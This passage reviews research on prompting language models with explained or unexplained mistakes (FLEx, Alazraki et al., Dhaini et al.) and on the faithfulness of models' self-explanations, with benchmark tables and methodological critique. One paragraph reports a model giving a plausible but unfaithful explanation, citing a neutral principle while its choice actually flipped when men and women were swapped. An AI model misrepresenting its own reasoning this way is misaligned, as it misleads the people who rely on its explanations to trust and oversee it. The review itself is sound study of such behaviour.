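The prefix raised these models by 2.5 points on average, to almost exactly the level Alibaba had reported without it. A different wording of the ordinary prompt might therefore have produced the same gain. The smallest models show a similar pattern with retrieval. Before they were trained to follow instructions, Qwen-0.5B and Qwen-1.5B scored 41.6% and 68.5% with four solved examples in the prompt. In the FLEx study, one retrieved example brought them to 40.2% and 69.4%, from much lower baselines.

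This problem also affects the comparison of explanations. An explanation passes the FLEx check only if the model's new response has a correct answer inside the tags, so the check tends to reject explanations that make the model omit the tags. Verified explanations may therefore owe some of their advantage to keeping the answer in the required format. Avsian and colleagues could test this by rescoring the existing responses with a more lenient program and reporting how many lacked tags.

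None of this explains the larger models' results on ReasonIF, where a model's reasoning had to follow a specific instruction to count as correct. Qwen-32B gained 18 points there with verified explanations and lost 9 with unverified ones.

### Condensing the explanations and choosing a summary

Putting the original, uncondensed explanations into the prompt worked worse than the chosen summary in 30 of the 33 pairs. An annotator writes each explanation about a particular answer, so a comment like "You misread the problem" makes little sense before a question the model has not yet tried. On ReasonIF, an explanation that all text must be in capitals may also distract the model from the different instruction in the new question. Gemma-27B fell from 75.0% to 45.7% on that benchmark with the uncondensed explanations.

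However, the chosen summary is the best of 50 candidates by J, the score that compares how a summary and the original explanations shift the model's hidden states. The uncondensed explanations come in only one version. A fairer test of condensing would compare them with a typical candidate, such as the one with the median J. On CounterBench, that candidate gained 2.8 points and the uncondensed explanations gained 2.2, so condensing made little difference. On ReasonIF, condensing helped much more, since the median candidate gained 5.6 points and the uncondensed explanations lost 3.9.

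Choosing the summary with the highest J instead of the median one added 5.9 points on CounterBench, 2.1 on GSM8K and 6.2 on ReasonIF. That is two thirds of the total gain on CounterBench and about half on ReasonIF, and it exceeds the total gain on GSM8K. A developer who had people explain the errors and summarized the explanations only once would probably get much less than the published gains.

The highest-ranked summary beat the median one in 32 of the 33 pairs and tied with it in the other. J was much less reliable lower in the ranking, and the lowest-ranked summary beat the median one in 8 pairs. It is unusual for a score to separate the first from the middle so much better than the middle from the last. Results for all 50 candidates would show how closely J follows accuracy.

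Most of the benefit of J also seems to depend on the cluster weights. Without them, the chosen summary gained 3.5 points on CounterBench, nothing on GSM8K and 6.8 on ReasonIF, only slightly more than the median summary did. Avsian and colleagues call the unweighted version the original score and support the weighted one with results from the test questions. If they adopted the weights because of those results, the test questions influenced the method's design, and the method may gain less on new questions.

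### Prefixes made for other models

A developer who switches models would like to keep the old prefix. To test whether prefixes transfer between models, Avsian and colleagues gave Qwen-7B the prefixes they had made for the other ten models. The first three columns of the table show how each prefix changed Qwen-7B's accuracy on the benchmark that prefix came from. The last column shows how the CounterBench prefix changed Qwen-7B's accuracy on CLadder, a different test of causal reasoning.

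| Prefix made for | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF | CLadder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1B | +0.9 | −0.4 | −15.3 | +1.4 |
| Gemma-4B | −0.1 | −0.9 | −16.6 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-12B | +4.1 | +0.2 | −21.3 | +1.8 |
| Gemma-27B | +2.9 | +0.8 | +4.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-0.5B | +5.4 | −0.7 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| Qwen-1.5B | +5.8 | −0.4 | −8.0 | +2.4 |
| Qwen-3B | +4.6 | −0.4 | +23.7 | +2.3 |
| Qwen-7B (its own) | +8.1 | +0.8 | +21.4 | +1.5 |
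| Qwen-14B | +6.7 | −0.7 | +33.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen-32B | +2.1 | +1.8 | −8.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen-72B | +3.8 | −1.2 | −24.3 | +2.3 |

On CounterBench, nine of the ten borrowed prefixes helped Qwen-7B. Their average gain was 3.6 points, a little under half the gain from Qwen-7B's own prefix. Prefixes from other Qwen models raised its score by 4.7 points on average and those from Gemma models by 2.0, which may mean that related models make similar mistakes.

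The paper's main text discusses transfer only on CounterBench and CLadder, and the results on the other two benchmarks, reported in an appendix, are worse. On GSM8K, seven of the ten borrowed prefixes lowered accuracy slightly, though all the changes are small enough to be chance. On ReasonIF, seven also lowered it, some by a great deal. Qwen-72B's prefix raised its own model to 93.7% but lowered Qwen-7B from 46.3% to 22.0%. Qwen-14B's prefix raised Qwen-7B to 79.3%, well above the 67.7% Qwen-7B reached with its own prefix. Because the effect varies this much, it is worth testing an old prefix again before relying on it with a new model.

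### Transfer to other kinds of question

The CounterBench results already involve some transfer between kinds of question. The benchmark has 1,000 questions of four types and 200 of a fifth, "backdoor" type, in which one event causes both the event that the question removes and something later in the chain, as when Blorn causes both Fizo and Plim. FLEx's training split comes from a file labelled "backdoor" and has 200 questions, while its test split has 1,000, so people apparently explained errors on the fifth type and the prefix helped with the other four. This makes the 8.7-point average gain more impressive than it would be on questions of the same type, although all five types use the same invented names and style of wording.

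CLadder is less similar to CounterBench. Its questions include familiar situations and ones that contradict common sense. The CounterBench prefixes raised Qwen-7B's accuracy on CLadder by 0.1 to 2.4 points, with an average of 1.5. The test has 10,112 questions, so most of these gains are probably too large to be chance. But all eleven are measured against the same baseline score, and if that score was slightly low by chance, every gain is inflated. The prefix made from Qwen-7B's own mistakes did no better than the average, so the benefit that transfers is evidently not specific to those mistakes.

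A prompt written by specialists did much better on part of CLadder. Chen and colleagues designed CoIn, which takes the model through five steps:

1. List the causal links.
2. Work out what must have happened.
3. Make the imagined change.
4. Recompute the consequences.
5. Check the result for consistency.

On CLadder's counterfactual questions, Gemini 1.5 models scored 64.8% with an earlier prompt for causal reasoning and 79.0% with CoIn. The FLEx test used different models and seems to have covered all of CLadder, including questions for which lessons about imagined changes may be irrelevant. CoIn also uses a much longer prompt with worked examples. Still, if a task has an exact procedure, writing it in the prompt may work better than deriving rules from a few mistakes.

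### Tasks and models that FLEx has not covered

Avsian and colleagues name three limitations. A few explained errors may leave out many of a model's failures, especially on tasks that call for varied reasoning. The explanations depend on the annotators' skill, and even a verified one can be incomplete, too specific or wrong. The benchmarks contain only single questions with short final answers, so they don't test long conversations, long texts or programming.

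The FLEx experiments also included no frontier models, the most capable available. The Qwen-2.5 models date from 2024 and the Gemma-3 models from 2025, and none of the eleven is a reasoning model. Among the models tested, the gains did not shrink as model size increased. But Qwen-72B is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and newer models may make fewer errors that a short rule can correct.

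CounterBench is still usable for such a test. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) ran six frontier models on it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first. The ranking agreed only weakly with a general index of model ability (the rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order). Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a model's general ability may poorly predict how many errors it makes on these questions, and so how many a prefix could correct.

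## Showing mistakes without explaining them

In LEAP and FLEx, most of the work goes into explaining what went wrong. It would take less work to put a wrong answer in the prompt next to the right one and leave the model to infer the difference. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) found in *No Need for Explanations* that this usually works better on mathematics problems than including an explanation.

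### Three prompts with eight examples

Alazraki and colleagues compared three few-shot prompts that use the same eight questions. The first gives a correct worked solution to each question, as in ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The second, which they call explicit learning, shows a wrong answer, an explanation of the error, and then the correct answer. The third, which they call implicit learning, shows the wrong and correct answers without the explanation.

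In one example, Bill buys 50 donuts and eats 2, a secretary takes 4, and his coworkers steal half of what remains. The correct solution takes half of 44 and leaves 22. In the wrong answer, the coworkers steal 25, half of the original 50, and 23 donuts remain. The version with an explanation adds that the coworkers should have taken half of the remaining 44.

The study covered seven models: Meta's Llama 3 70B, Amazon's Titan Text G1 Express, Microsoft's WizardLM-2 and four versions of Cohere's Command R. The problems came from GSM8K, AQuA, ASDiv and PRM800K. ASDiv is another set of word problems, and PRM800K is a harder set in which people have marked each step of a solution as right or wrong. The models had to label a solution as right or wrong, edit a wrong solution until it was right, or solve a new problem. On PRM800K they also labelled individual steps. This makes 91 combinations of model,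 dataset and task.

For three of the four datasets, the wrong answers in the examples came from older or smaller models, such as LLaMA 30B and Llama 2 7B. Unlike LEAP and FLEx, these prompts therefore do not show the tested models their own mistakes.

### How much the explanations cost

The unexplained prompt beat the explained one in 88% of the combinations and the correct-only prompt in 85%. Its average lead over the explained prompt was 6.2 points for labelling whole solutions, 2.2 for editing and 1.9 for solving new problems, which is the task closest to what a correction prefix has to do. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with explained mistakes, then with unexplained ones.

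| Model | GSM8K | ASDiv | AQuA | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.8 → 93.3 | 91.5 → 91.1 | 55.1 → 56.4 | 48.1 → 48.4 |
| Command R, March 2024 | 56.7 → 60.5 | 69.6 → 70.1 | 17.8 → 19.1 | 13.0 → 14.8 |
| Command R+, April 2024 | 76.0 → 79.9 | 83.9 → 85.3 | 31.1 → 35.8 | 18.1 → 21.1 |
| Command R, August 2024 | 75.9 → 79.2 | 80.9 → 84.8 | 39.1 → 40.5 | 30.8 → 32.1 |
| Command R+, August 2024 | 82.0 → 86.3 | 89.9 → 90.4 | 43.2 → 47.8 | 26.8 → 29.7 |
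| Titan Text G1 Express | 33.2 → 34.7 | 61.1 → 62.8 | 8.8 → 11.0 | 7.6 → 5.8 |
| WizardLM-2 | 91.5 → 91.5 | 91.4 → 90.6 | 58.0 → 62.1 | 60.8 → 61.1 |

Leaving out the explanations helped in 24 of these 28 cases, but the benefit varied by model. The four Cohere models gained 2.7 points on average and the other three gained 0.7. With different models, the overall average gain of 1.9 points could easily have been half as large.

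Compared with showing correct answers only, showing unexplained mistakes raised scores by 1.6 points, and showing explained mistakes lowered them by about 0.3 points. Adding the explanations thus cancelled the benefit of showing the mistakes. There are exceptions here too. The March version of Command R solved 63.1% of GSM8K with correct answers only, 60.5% with unexplained mistakes and 56.7% with explained ones. On ASDiv, its score fell from 77.6% with correct answers only to about 70% with mistakes, whether or not they were explained. Both versions of Command R+ also did best on PRM800K with correct answers only.

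Alazraki and colleagues ran every test five times, and the scores barely changed between runs. But they set the temperature to 0 and used the same eight example questions each time, so the runs do not show how much the results depend on the choice of examples. That choice could matter here too, since FLEx scores varied widely from one prefix to another.

### Do explanations over-constrain the model?

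In their abstract, Alazraki and colleagues write that explanations "over-constrain the model", meaning that the model follows the explanations in its prompt too closely and does not adapt to the new problem. The paper reports several tests of this idea and of rival accounts, but none settles the question.

Alazraki and colleagues first tested whether wrong answers help only because they make the prompt longer. They extended the correct-only prompt from eight examples to fourteen, which made it about as long as the prompt with unexplained wrong answers. The prompt with wrong answers still did better in over 80% of the combinations.

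The result is weaker for solving alone. The unexplained prompt scored higher in 20 of 28 cases, with an average lead of 0.9 points. Some of its largest gains over the original eight examples mostly disappeared when it was compared with fourteen correct examples. For example, the August version of Command R+ solved 75.6% of GSM8K with eight correct examples, 85.2% with fourteen, and 86.3% with eight pairs of wrong and correct answers. Adding correct examples alone therefore achieved most of the improvement.

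In a second length test, Alazraki and colleagues gave the model two correct solutions for each question in the prompt instead of a wrong one and a correct one. This is a closer comparison because only the correctness of the extra answer changes. They tested one model, Command R+, on three datasets. On GSM8K, it solved 76.9% of the problems with two correct solutions and 81.1% with a wrong and a correct one. The gap was smaller on ASDiv, where the scores were 85.0% and 85.5%.

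The two tests suggest that wrong answers are modestly useful, but they don't show why explanations hurt. The prompt with explanations is the longest of the three, so its length alone could be the problem. To rule this out, someone would have to replace the explanations with neutral text of the same length, or attach each explanation to the wrong question.

Alazraki and colleagues next tested what the models had learned about errors by asking them to explain whether new GSM8K solutions were right or wrong. Four machine-learning experts rated 100 explanations from each prompt as poor (0), fair (1) or good (2), without knowing which prompt had produced them. The average ratings were 0.68 for the correct-only prompt, 1.01 for the explained prompt and 0.98 for the unexplained one.

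The models could therefore explain errors about equally well whether or not they had first seen eight explanations. This is good evidence that they didn't need those explanations for this purpose, but it is no evidence that the explanations did harm, since the prompt that included them was rated marginally higher. With 100 model-written explanations for each prompt, the comparison could also have missed a real difference of 0.1 in either direction.

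The main evidence that explanations over-constrain the models is that the models copy them. Alazraki and colleagues measured how many two-word sequences the generated explanations shared with those in the prompt. The similarity was 0.152 for the explained prompt, 0.093 for the unexplained one and 0.086 for the correct-only one. Models given explained examples also wrote 373 characters on average, close to the 423 characters of the explanations they had seen, while models given unexplained examples wrote 237.

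This shows that the models imitated the style of the explanations, as models normally do with few-shot examples, but not that imitation made them solve fewer problems. If it had, a model's wrong answers should resemble the examples more closely than its correct ones, and Alazraki and colleagues do not report that comparison. They are more careful in the body of the paper than in the abstract, saying only that overfitting "may be responsible" for the lower scores.

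A simpler possibility is that some of the explanations were bad. The one about Bill's donuts places the error in line 2 of the wrong answer, where the secretary correctly takes 4 donuts, but the mistake is in line 3. It also doesn't mention a second error, since 50 − 2 − 4 − 25 is 19, not 23.

In another example, Boris divides 92 sweets among 4 bowls and removes 3 from each, which leaves 20 in a bowl. The wrong answer subtracts 3 from 92. The explanation gives two corrections, to divide before subtracting and to subtract 12 instead of 3. Either correction alone gives 20, but applying both gives 92 ÷ 4 − 12 = 11.

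At least two of the eight explanations in the GSM8K prompt are therefore misleading. A model that learned from them carefully could do worse than one shown only the two answers. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests, namely that explanations of this quality, attached to individual examples, did not help these models with mathematics.

### Gains with explanations included

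*Error Reflection Prompting*, published a few months earlier, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Li, Yraola and colleagues (2025) used four examples in almost the same format as the explained prompt, each with a wrong answer, a list of its errors and the correct answer. In one example, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each parent. The wrong answer adds only two toys, and the error listed is that it combines the parents' presents into one.

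| Benchmark | GPT-3.5, correct only | GPT-3.5, explained mistakes | GPT-4, correct only | GPT-4, explained mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.6 | 77.8 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| AQuA | 54.3 | 58.7 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| MATH | 40.2 | 41.1 | 54.1 | 54.8 |
| StrategyQA | 65.3 | 66.1 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| CSQA | 75.8 | 77.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 |

The last two benchmarks test common sense. All ten scores rose, but GPT-4 gained at most 1 point. Its gain on AQuA was 2 of 254 questions. Li and colleagues note that the method appears to lose its effect as models get larger.

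These results are compatible with those of Alazraki and colleagues, because Li and colleagues did not test a prompt that showed wrong answers without explanations. The mistakes alone might have produced the same gains or larger ones. Two variants suggest that what accompanies the mistakes can lower accuracy. When a model generated the errors and the wrong solutions, GPT-3.5 rose to 79.8% on GSM8K but fell to 48.0% on AQuA, 6.3 points below its score with the correct-only prompt. When Li and colleagues added error categories to the StrategyQA prompt, GPT-3.5 fell to 62.9% and GPT-4 to 76.0%, both below their scores with the correct-only prompt.

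### Mistakes that nobody would make

An older study makes it doubtful that models use the wrong answers to learn which mistakes to avoid. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) also showed correct and wrong solutions side by side, but they made the wrong ones with a program that shuffled the numbers or names in the correct ones. In one problem, James sends a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. In the correct solution, he writes 6 pages a week to each friend, which makes 12 pages a week and 624 a year. In the shuffled version, he writes 624 pages a week to each friend but only 12 pages a year. The prompt labels this reasoning a "wrong explanation" but doesn't identify the error.

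With four such examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle, a set of factual questions. But the GSM8K baseline was low. In the LEAP study, a GPT-3.5-turbo model scored 76.4% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, so a better baseline prompt might have produced much of the GSM8K gain.

Before choosing the shuffling method, Chia and colleagues compared five kinds of wrong reasoning on GSM8K. Accuracy improved least, to 76.0%, with the kind most like a real mistake, which had relevant steps but faulty logic. It improved most, to 80.2%, with solutions that used the right numbers but were about something else, such as the length of someone's hair in a problem about chocolates. Part of this difference could be chance, since there were only 500 test questions. Still, GPT-3.5-Turbo was unlikely to make such off-topic errors, so a warning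 against them can hardly have helped.

Voting through self-consistency also helped more with the contrastive prompt, adding 7.2 points on GSM8K compared with 1.8 for the ordinary prompt. Voting removes chance slips but not recurring errors, so the errors that remained with the contrastive prompt must have varied more from one attempt to the next. The contrast may have made the model less likely to stick to a single line of reasoning, which would help it without teaching it anything about a particular mistake.

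### Whether this carries over to newer models

All three studies use few-shot prompts with correct answers as their baseline, which may no longer be the right comparison for newer models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on GSM8K and MATH, with no examples and with up to eight correct ones. After the researchers corrected an error in their scoring program, most of the stronger models did as well or better without examples. The examples had at first seemed to help on GSM8K, but the program was taking the last number in a response as the answer, while the prompt asked for the answer in a box.

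The models appeared to make little use of the examples. In most tests, replacing half the words in them with "XXX" made no significant difference. Examples still helped older and weaker models, such as Llama-2-7B. The August version of Command R+ gained almost 10 points on GSM8K from six additional correct examples. It may have been in this group, or the examples may have made its answers easier to score. Either way, a 1.6-point lead over a few-shot prompt does not show that unexplained mistakes would beat simply asking the model to reason step by step, which is the baseline in the FLEx study.

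The same experiments support the suspicion that retrieval helped the smallest models in the FLEx study mainly with formatting. With corrected scoring, Cheng, Pan and colleagues found that one of those models, Qwen-1.5B, did best with no examples.

Showing a reasoning model a wrong answer can make it more likely to repeat the error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong draft solutions to a problem and told them to check each draft before solving it. They used only problems that strong open models solved some of the time. On the ten problems selected from a 2024 competition, one wrong draft reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same problems, and by about 6 points on two other sets.

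Scores still fell substantially on most benchmarks when the models were told that the draft was wrong. The researchers also used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because a program can compare the structure of its solutions. Even when the prompt identified the draft as wrong, the new solutions were closer to it in structure than solutions written without the draft were.

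In Alazraki and colleagues' experiments, the wrong answers belonged to other questions and a correct answer followed each one, so they should influence the model much less. Nobody has measured this effect for reasoning models in that format. But it is directly relevant to the FLEx check, in which a model rereads its own wrong response before trying again. A sound explanation could fail the check because the wrong response still influences the model, and the annotator would then revise or discard the explanation unnecessarily.

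### Is FLEx wrong to use explanations?

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Alazraki and colleagues attached each explanation to its own example, while FLEx condenses several explanations into general rules. Avsian and colleagues found that these rules work better than uncondensed explanations.

The subject matter also differs. Alazraki and colleagues tested only mathematics, where FLEx gained least. In a worked calculation, the first line that differs between the wrong and correct solutions often reveals the error. On CounterBench, two chains of reasoning can differ in many ways. A model may not be able to tell from a few pairs that either of two causes is enough, so an explanation adds more there than in mathematics.

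The solutions-only version of FLEx brought no benefit on average. It came close to testing the effect of showing mistakes without explaining them, since GPT-4o mini apparently saw the wrong responses as well as the solutions. But it tested whether GPT-4o mini could state the lesson in words, and a model might use the contrast between two answers without being able to describe it.

A direct comparison would use the same frozen model and the same errors for each prompt. One prompt would contain the wrong and correct answers, another would add verified explanations, and a third would contain only the condensed prefix. The comparison should include current reasoning models, since both studies used older, non-reasoning models. It would also have to account for annotation work and prompt length. Unexplained pairs require only a reference solution and a wrong answer, with no annotator, but eight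 of them add well over 1,000 tokens to every prompt, several times the length of a typical FLEx prefix.

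## Who writes the explanation, and what happens when it does not fit

An explanation in a prompt can justify a right answer instead of diagnosing a wrong one. In 2022 several research groups, including Lampinen and colleagues, studied whether such explanations make few-shot examples more useful. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested four language models on three tasks that require reasoning about a short text. The strongest model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, gained 5 to 15 points of accuracy when each example gave an explanation before the answer. The other three gained at most a few points on each task, and sometimes lost accuracy.

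The order of explanation and answer made a large difference on some tasks. One was e-SNLI, where a model has to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 56.8% when the examples in the prompt had no explanations, 41.8% when it explained before answering and 59.4% when it answered before explaining.

Ye and Durrett also checked the explanations that the models wrote. In one case, InstructGPT wrote that a manga series had 64 chapters and answered 64, but the text said 24. It had taken the 64 from a sentence about a different subject. On a set of artificial puzzles, when InstructGPT answered before explaining, 95% of its explanations supported its answer but only 52% agreed with the puzzle's text. False explanations usually came with wrong answers, so Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers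 to each puzzle and rejected those with false explanations. This raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

### Explanations from people, other models and the model itself

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) asked whose explanations help most. They gave each model questions from a benchmark without examples and collected the ones it got wrong. They then put six of these into its prompt, each with the right answer and an explanation, and tested it on the benchmark's remaining questions. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and averaged each score over five runs.

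The six benchmarks are e-SNLI, GSM8K, ECQA, SNARKS, BOOLEAN and Causal Judgment. ECQA has common-sense questions with five options. In SNARKS, the model picks the sarcastic sentence from two similar ones, and in BOOLEAN it works out whether a logical expression is true. In Causal Judgment, it predicts how a typical person would answer a question about what caused an event. The researchers used between 168 and 310 questions from each benchmark.

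The examples come from the model's errors, but the explanations cover only why the right answer is right, and the prompt never includes the wrong one. In one ECQA question, about what you do to hear testimony of how spirituality changes lives, the right answer is to go to church. The explanation, written by OpenAI's o3-mini, is that people share such experiences at church services. GPT-4o-mini's own explanation in the published example supports "paying attention" instead, and o3-mini's explanation does not address why that choice is wrong.

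For the main experiments, Dhaini and colleagues told each model the right answer and had it write a new explanation. On the five benchmarks other than GSM8K, accuracy averaged 4.7 points higher with these explanations than with the original ones, which supported the wrong answers. The other explanations came from GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, which were also given the right answers, and from people. Only ECQA and e-SNLI include human explanations.

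### Results by benchmark

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the four models. The first two columns of scores are for prompts with no examples, and the others are for prompts with six randomly chosen examples.

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Examples, no explanations | Model's own | Human | GPT-4o-mini's | o3-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
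| e-SNLI | 59.3 | 59.1 | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| SNARKS | 56.6 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 55.6 | none | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| BOOLEAN | 51.6 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 87.7 | none | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal Judgment | 58.7 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 | none | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K | 24.6 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 69.0 | none | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Explanations written by another model gave the best score on four of the five classification benchmarks, but by a large margin only on SNARKS and BOOLEAN. On ECQA, adding GPT-4o-mini's explanations to the examples raised the score by 0.8 points, and they did better than human explanations. In FLEx, unverified explanations by the same model lowered average accuracy. But on ECQA, GPT-4o-mini only had to justify an answer it was given, which is easier than working out what went wrong in a response.

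Human explanations scored highest on e-SNLI, but they beat examples with no explanations by only 0.2 points, less than one question. The models writing explanations were also at a disadvantage on this benchmark because they were instructed not to hint at the label. Human explanations in e-SNLI can nearly reveal the label, as when the second sentence calls a woman someone's grandmother and the annotator writes that she may not be. Human explanations can also be wrong. One published example says that two sentences mean the same thing, although the correct label is that neither implies nor contradicts the other.

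On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting beat every kind of explanation by at least 4 points. The largest gap was for Llama-70B, which scored 95.4% with chain-of-thought prompting, 88.9% with o3-mini's explanations and 55.2% with its own.

On the other benchmarks, the comparison with chain-of-thought prompting may slightly favour the explained prompts. The test leaves out the six example questions, all of which the model had got wrong. If the chain-of-thought scores cover every question, those six could lower them by up to 2 or 3 points on the smallest benchmarks, enough to reverse the result on Causal Judgment.

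### Explaining before or after the answer

Some of the difference attributed to who wrote the explanations may come from the prompt format. When the examples contain explanations from people or another model, the instruction is to explain and then answer, so the model reasons before it answers. When they contain the model's own explanations, the instruction is to answer first and then give a three-step explanation, although the six examples put the explanation first. In the published responses, Llama-70B answers an ECQA question before explaining, while Llama-8B explains first on BOOLEAN.

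GPT-4o-mini was both a tested model and one of the outside explainers, so it wrote both its "own" explanations and "GPT-4o-mini's", and it had the right answer in both cases. Yet on SNARKS it scored 51.2%, close to guessing, with the first kind and 80.5% with the second. On the other five benchmarks, its scores averaged 84.4% and 83.4%, respectively. Authorship cannot explain the gap on SNARKS. A likely reason is that the model chose a sentence first and justified its choice afterwards.

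Format also complicates the comparison with unexplained examples, which show only answers and encourage the model to answer immediately. A logical expression is hard to evaluate in a single step, and chain-of-thought prompting alone raised the BOOLEAN score from 51.6% to 80.6%. Dhaini and colleagues did not combine unexplained examples with a request to reason first, so it is unclear how much the models gained from the explanations in the prompt and how much from writing their own before answering.

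### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe an explanation by GPT-5.2 that was plausible but not faithful. The model had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that because the same number of people would die either way, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

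*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness means the explanation reflects the decision process. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the explanation, so the explanation must come before the answer.

Dhaini and colleagues scored the self-written explanations with two automatic measures. The first is adapted from the work of Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, and averages three scores between 0 and 1:

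F = (Q + C + K) / 3.

- For Q, the model writes at least five questions based on the explanation. Q is the share that the explanation can answer.
- For C, the model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, then answers the original question again with the new text. C is 1 if its answer changes and 0 otherwise.
- For K, the model names the five words that mattered most. If it still gives an answer when all five are missing, K is 0. Otherwise the words are removed one at a time, and K is the share of removals after which the model reports too little information.

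If an explanation answers four of five questions, the rewritten version changes the model's answer, and one of the five words is essential, F is (0.8 + 1 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.67.

The second measure is based on a test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). In the paper's example, Llama 2 rejects a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that it would accept the applicant, the model changes the degree to computer science. It accepts the edited résumé in a new conversation, so the edit identified something the decision depended on.

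Dhaini and colleagues changed this test by keeping the question the same and having the model edit its explanation to support another answer. The explanation counts as faithful if the model then switches to that answer. But this mostly tests whether the model follows an explanation in its prompt, since a model that followed any explanation would pass, however it had reached its first answer. The explanations used to correct a model's errors also support answers that the model did not give when it first tried the questions, so they cannot describe how it reached its own answers. The researchers caution that neither measure directly reveals a model's hidden reasoning.

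### Choosing explanations by faithfulness

The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations, as often as two coin tosses would. To compare them, Dhaini and colleagues had to convert the first score to a yes or no, and they chose a cut-off meant to count roughly the top quarter as faithful. But on GSM8K, at least 158 of Mistral's 250 explanations passed, so many must have tied at the cut-off. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the cut-off.

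Other measures of faithfulness are also unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested seven of them on pairs of altered models that give the same answer for different, known reasons. For example, one model treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer, so both deny that she is a singer. A good measure should give a higher score to the explanation that fits the model being tested, but all seven often did no better than chance.

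Selecting the six most faithful self-written explanations, rather than six at random, raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 points with the first measure of faithfulness and 0.9 with the second. Individual results varied far more: on GSM8K, Llama-70B gained 35.0 points with the first measure and 37.1 with the second, while Mistral lost 5.7 and 40.5. Without GSM8K, the first measure lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points.

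The second measure is how faithful the explanations are. On the five benchmarks other than GSM8K, choosing the least faithful explanations gained 2.8 points over random selection, while choosing the most faithful gained 1.1. On GSM8K, the least faithful explanations lowered accuracy by 38.3 points, so no simple rule about faithfulness fits both results.

Selecting different explanations also means selecting different questions, which accounts for part of Llama-70B's gain on GSM8K. When Dhaini and colleagues used the questions chosen by the first measure without any explanations, Llama-70B scored 88.4%, 16.6 points higher than the 71.8% it scored with random questions and no explanations.

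An explanation can also help predict a model's behaviour without helping the model do the task better. Mayne and colleagues had other models predict how 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, would answer a slightly altered question. Giving the predictors a model's explanation of its original answer removed 11% to 37% of their errors. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. A model's own explanations may therefore be a better guide to its behaviour than another model's. An explanation in a prompt, however, needs to help with the task, and an outside model that knows the right answer can write one that does.

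The models in the Dhaini study are small or old by current standards, so newer ones might explain their answers better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit the input to change their own answer, much as in the résumé example. Each doubling in model size went with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that worked. Mayne and colleagues used a different measure and found no clear trend with size among commercial models.

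### Swapped and unrelated explanations

If explanations help because of their content, an explanation for a different question should help less. To test this, Dhaini and colleagues kept the six questions and right answers chosen by the first faithfulness measure and replaced only the explanations. In one version, the new explanations came from other questions in the same benchmark. In the other, they came from a different benchmark, so an explanation of sarcasm might follow a logical expression.

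The next table compares both versions with two other conditions, in which the same six questions have matching explanations or none. o3-mini wrote the explanations for BOOLEAN and Causal Judgment, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the rest. The last two columns are calculated from the published drops in accuracy, assuming each drop is relative to the accuracy with matching explanations from the same model.

| Benchmark | No explanations | Matching | Swapped within the benchmark | From another benchmark |
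|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4 | 77.0 | 64.6 | 68.9 |
| e-SNLI | 73.7 | 74.3 | 58.1 | 63.0 |
| SNARKS | 61.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 69.1 |
| BOOLEAN | 73.2 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| Causal Judgment | 62.6 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 66.9 |

Matching explanations did better than either kind of mismatch on every benchmark, so the models respond to their content. But with the questions held constant, matching explanations clearly beat no explanations only on SNARKS and BOOLEAN, and they lowered accuracy on ECQA and GSM8K. The paper's general finding that explanations often help on classification therefore depends heavily on SNARKS and BOOLEAN.

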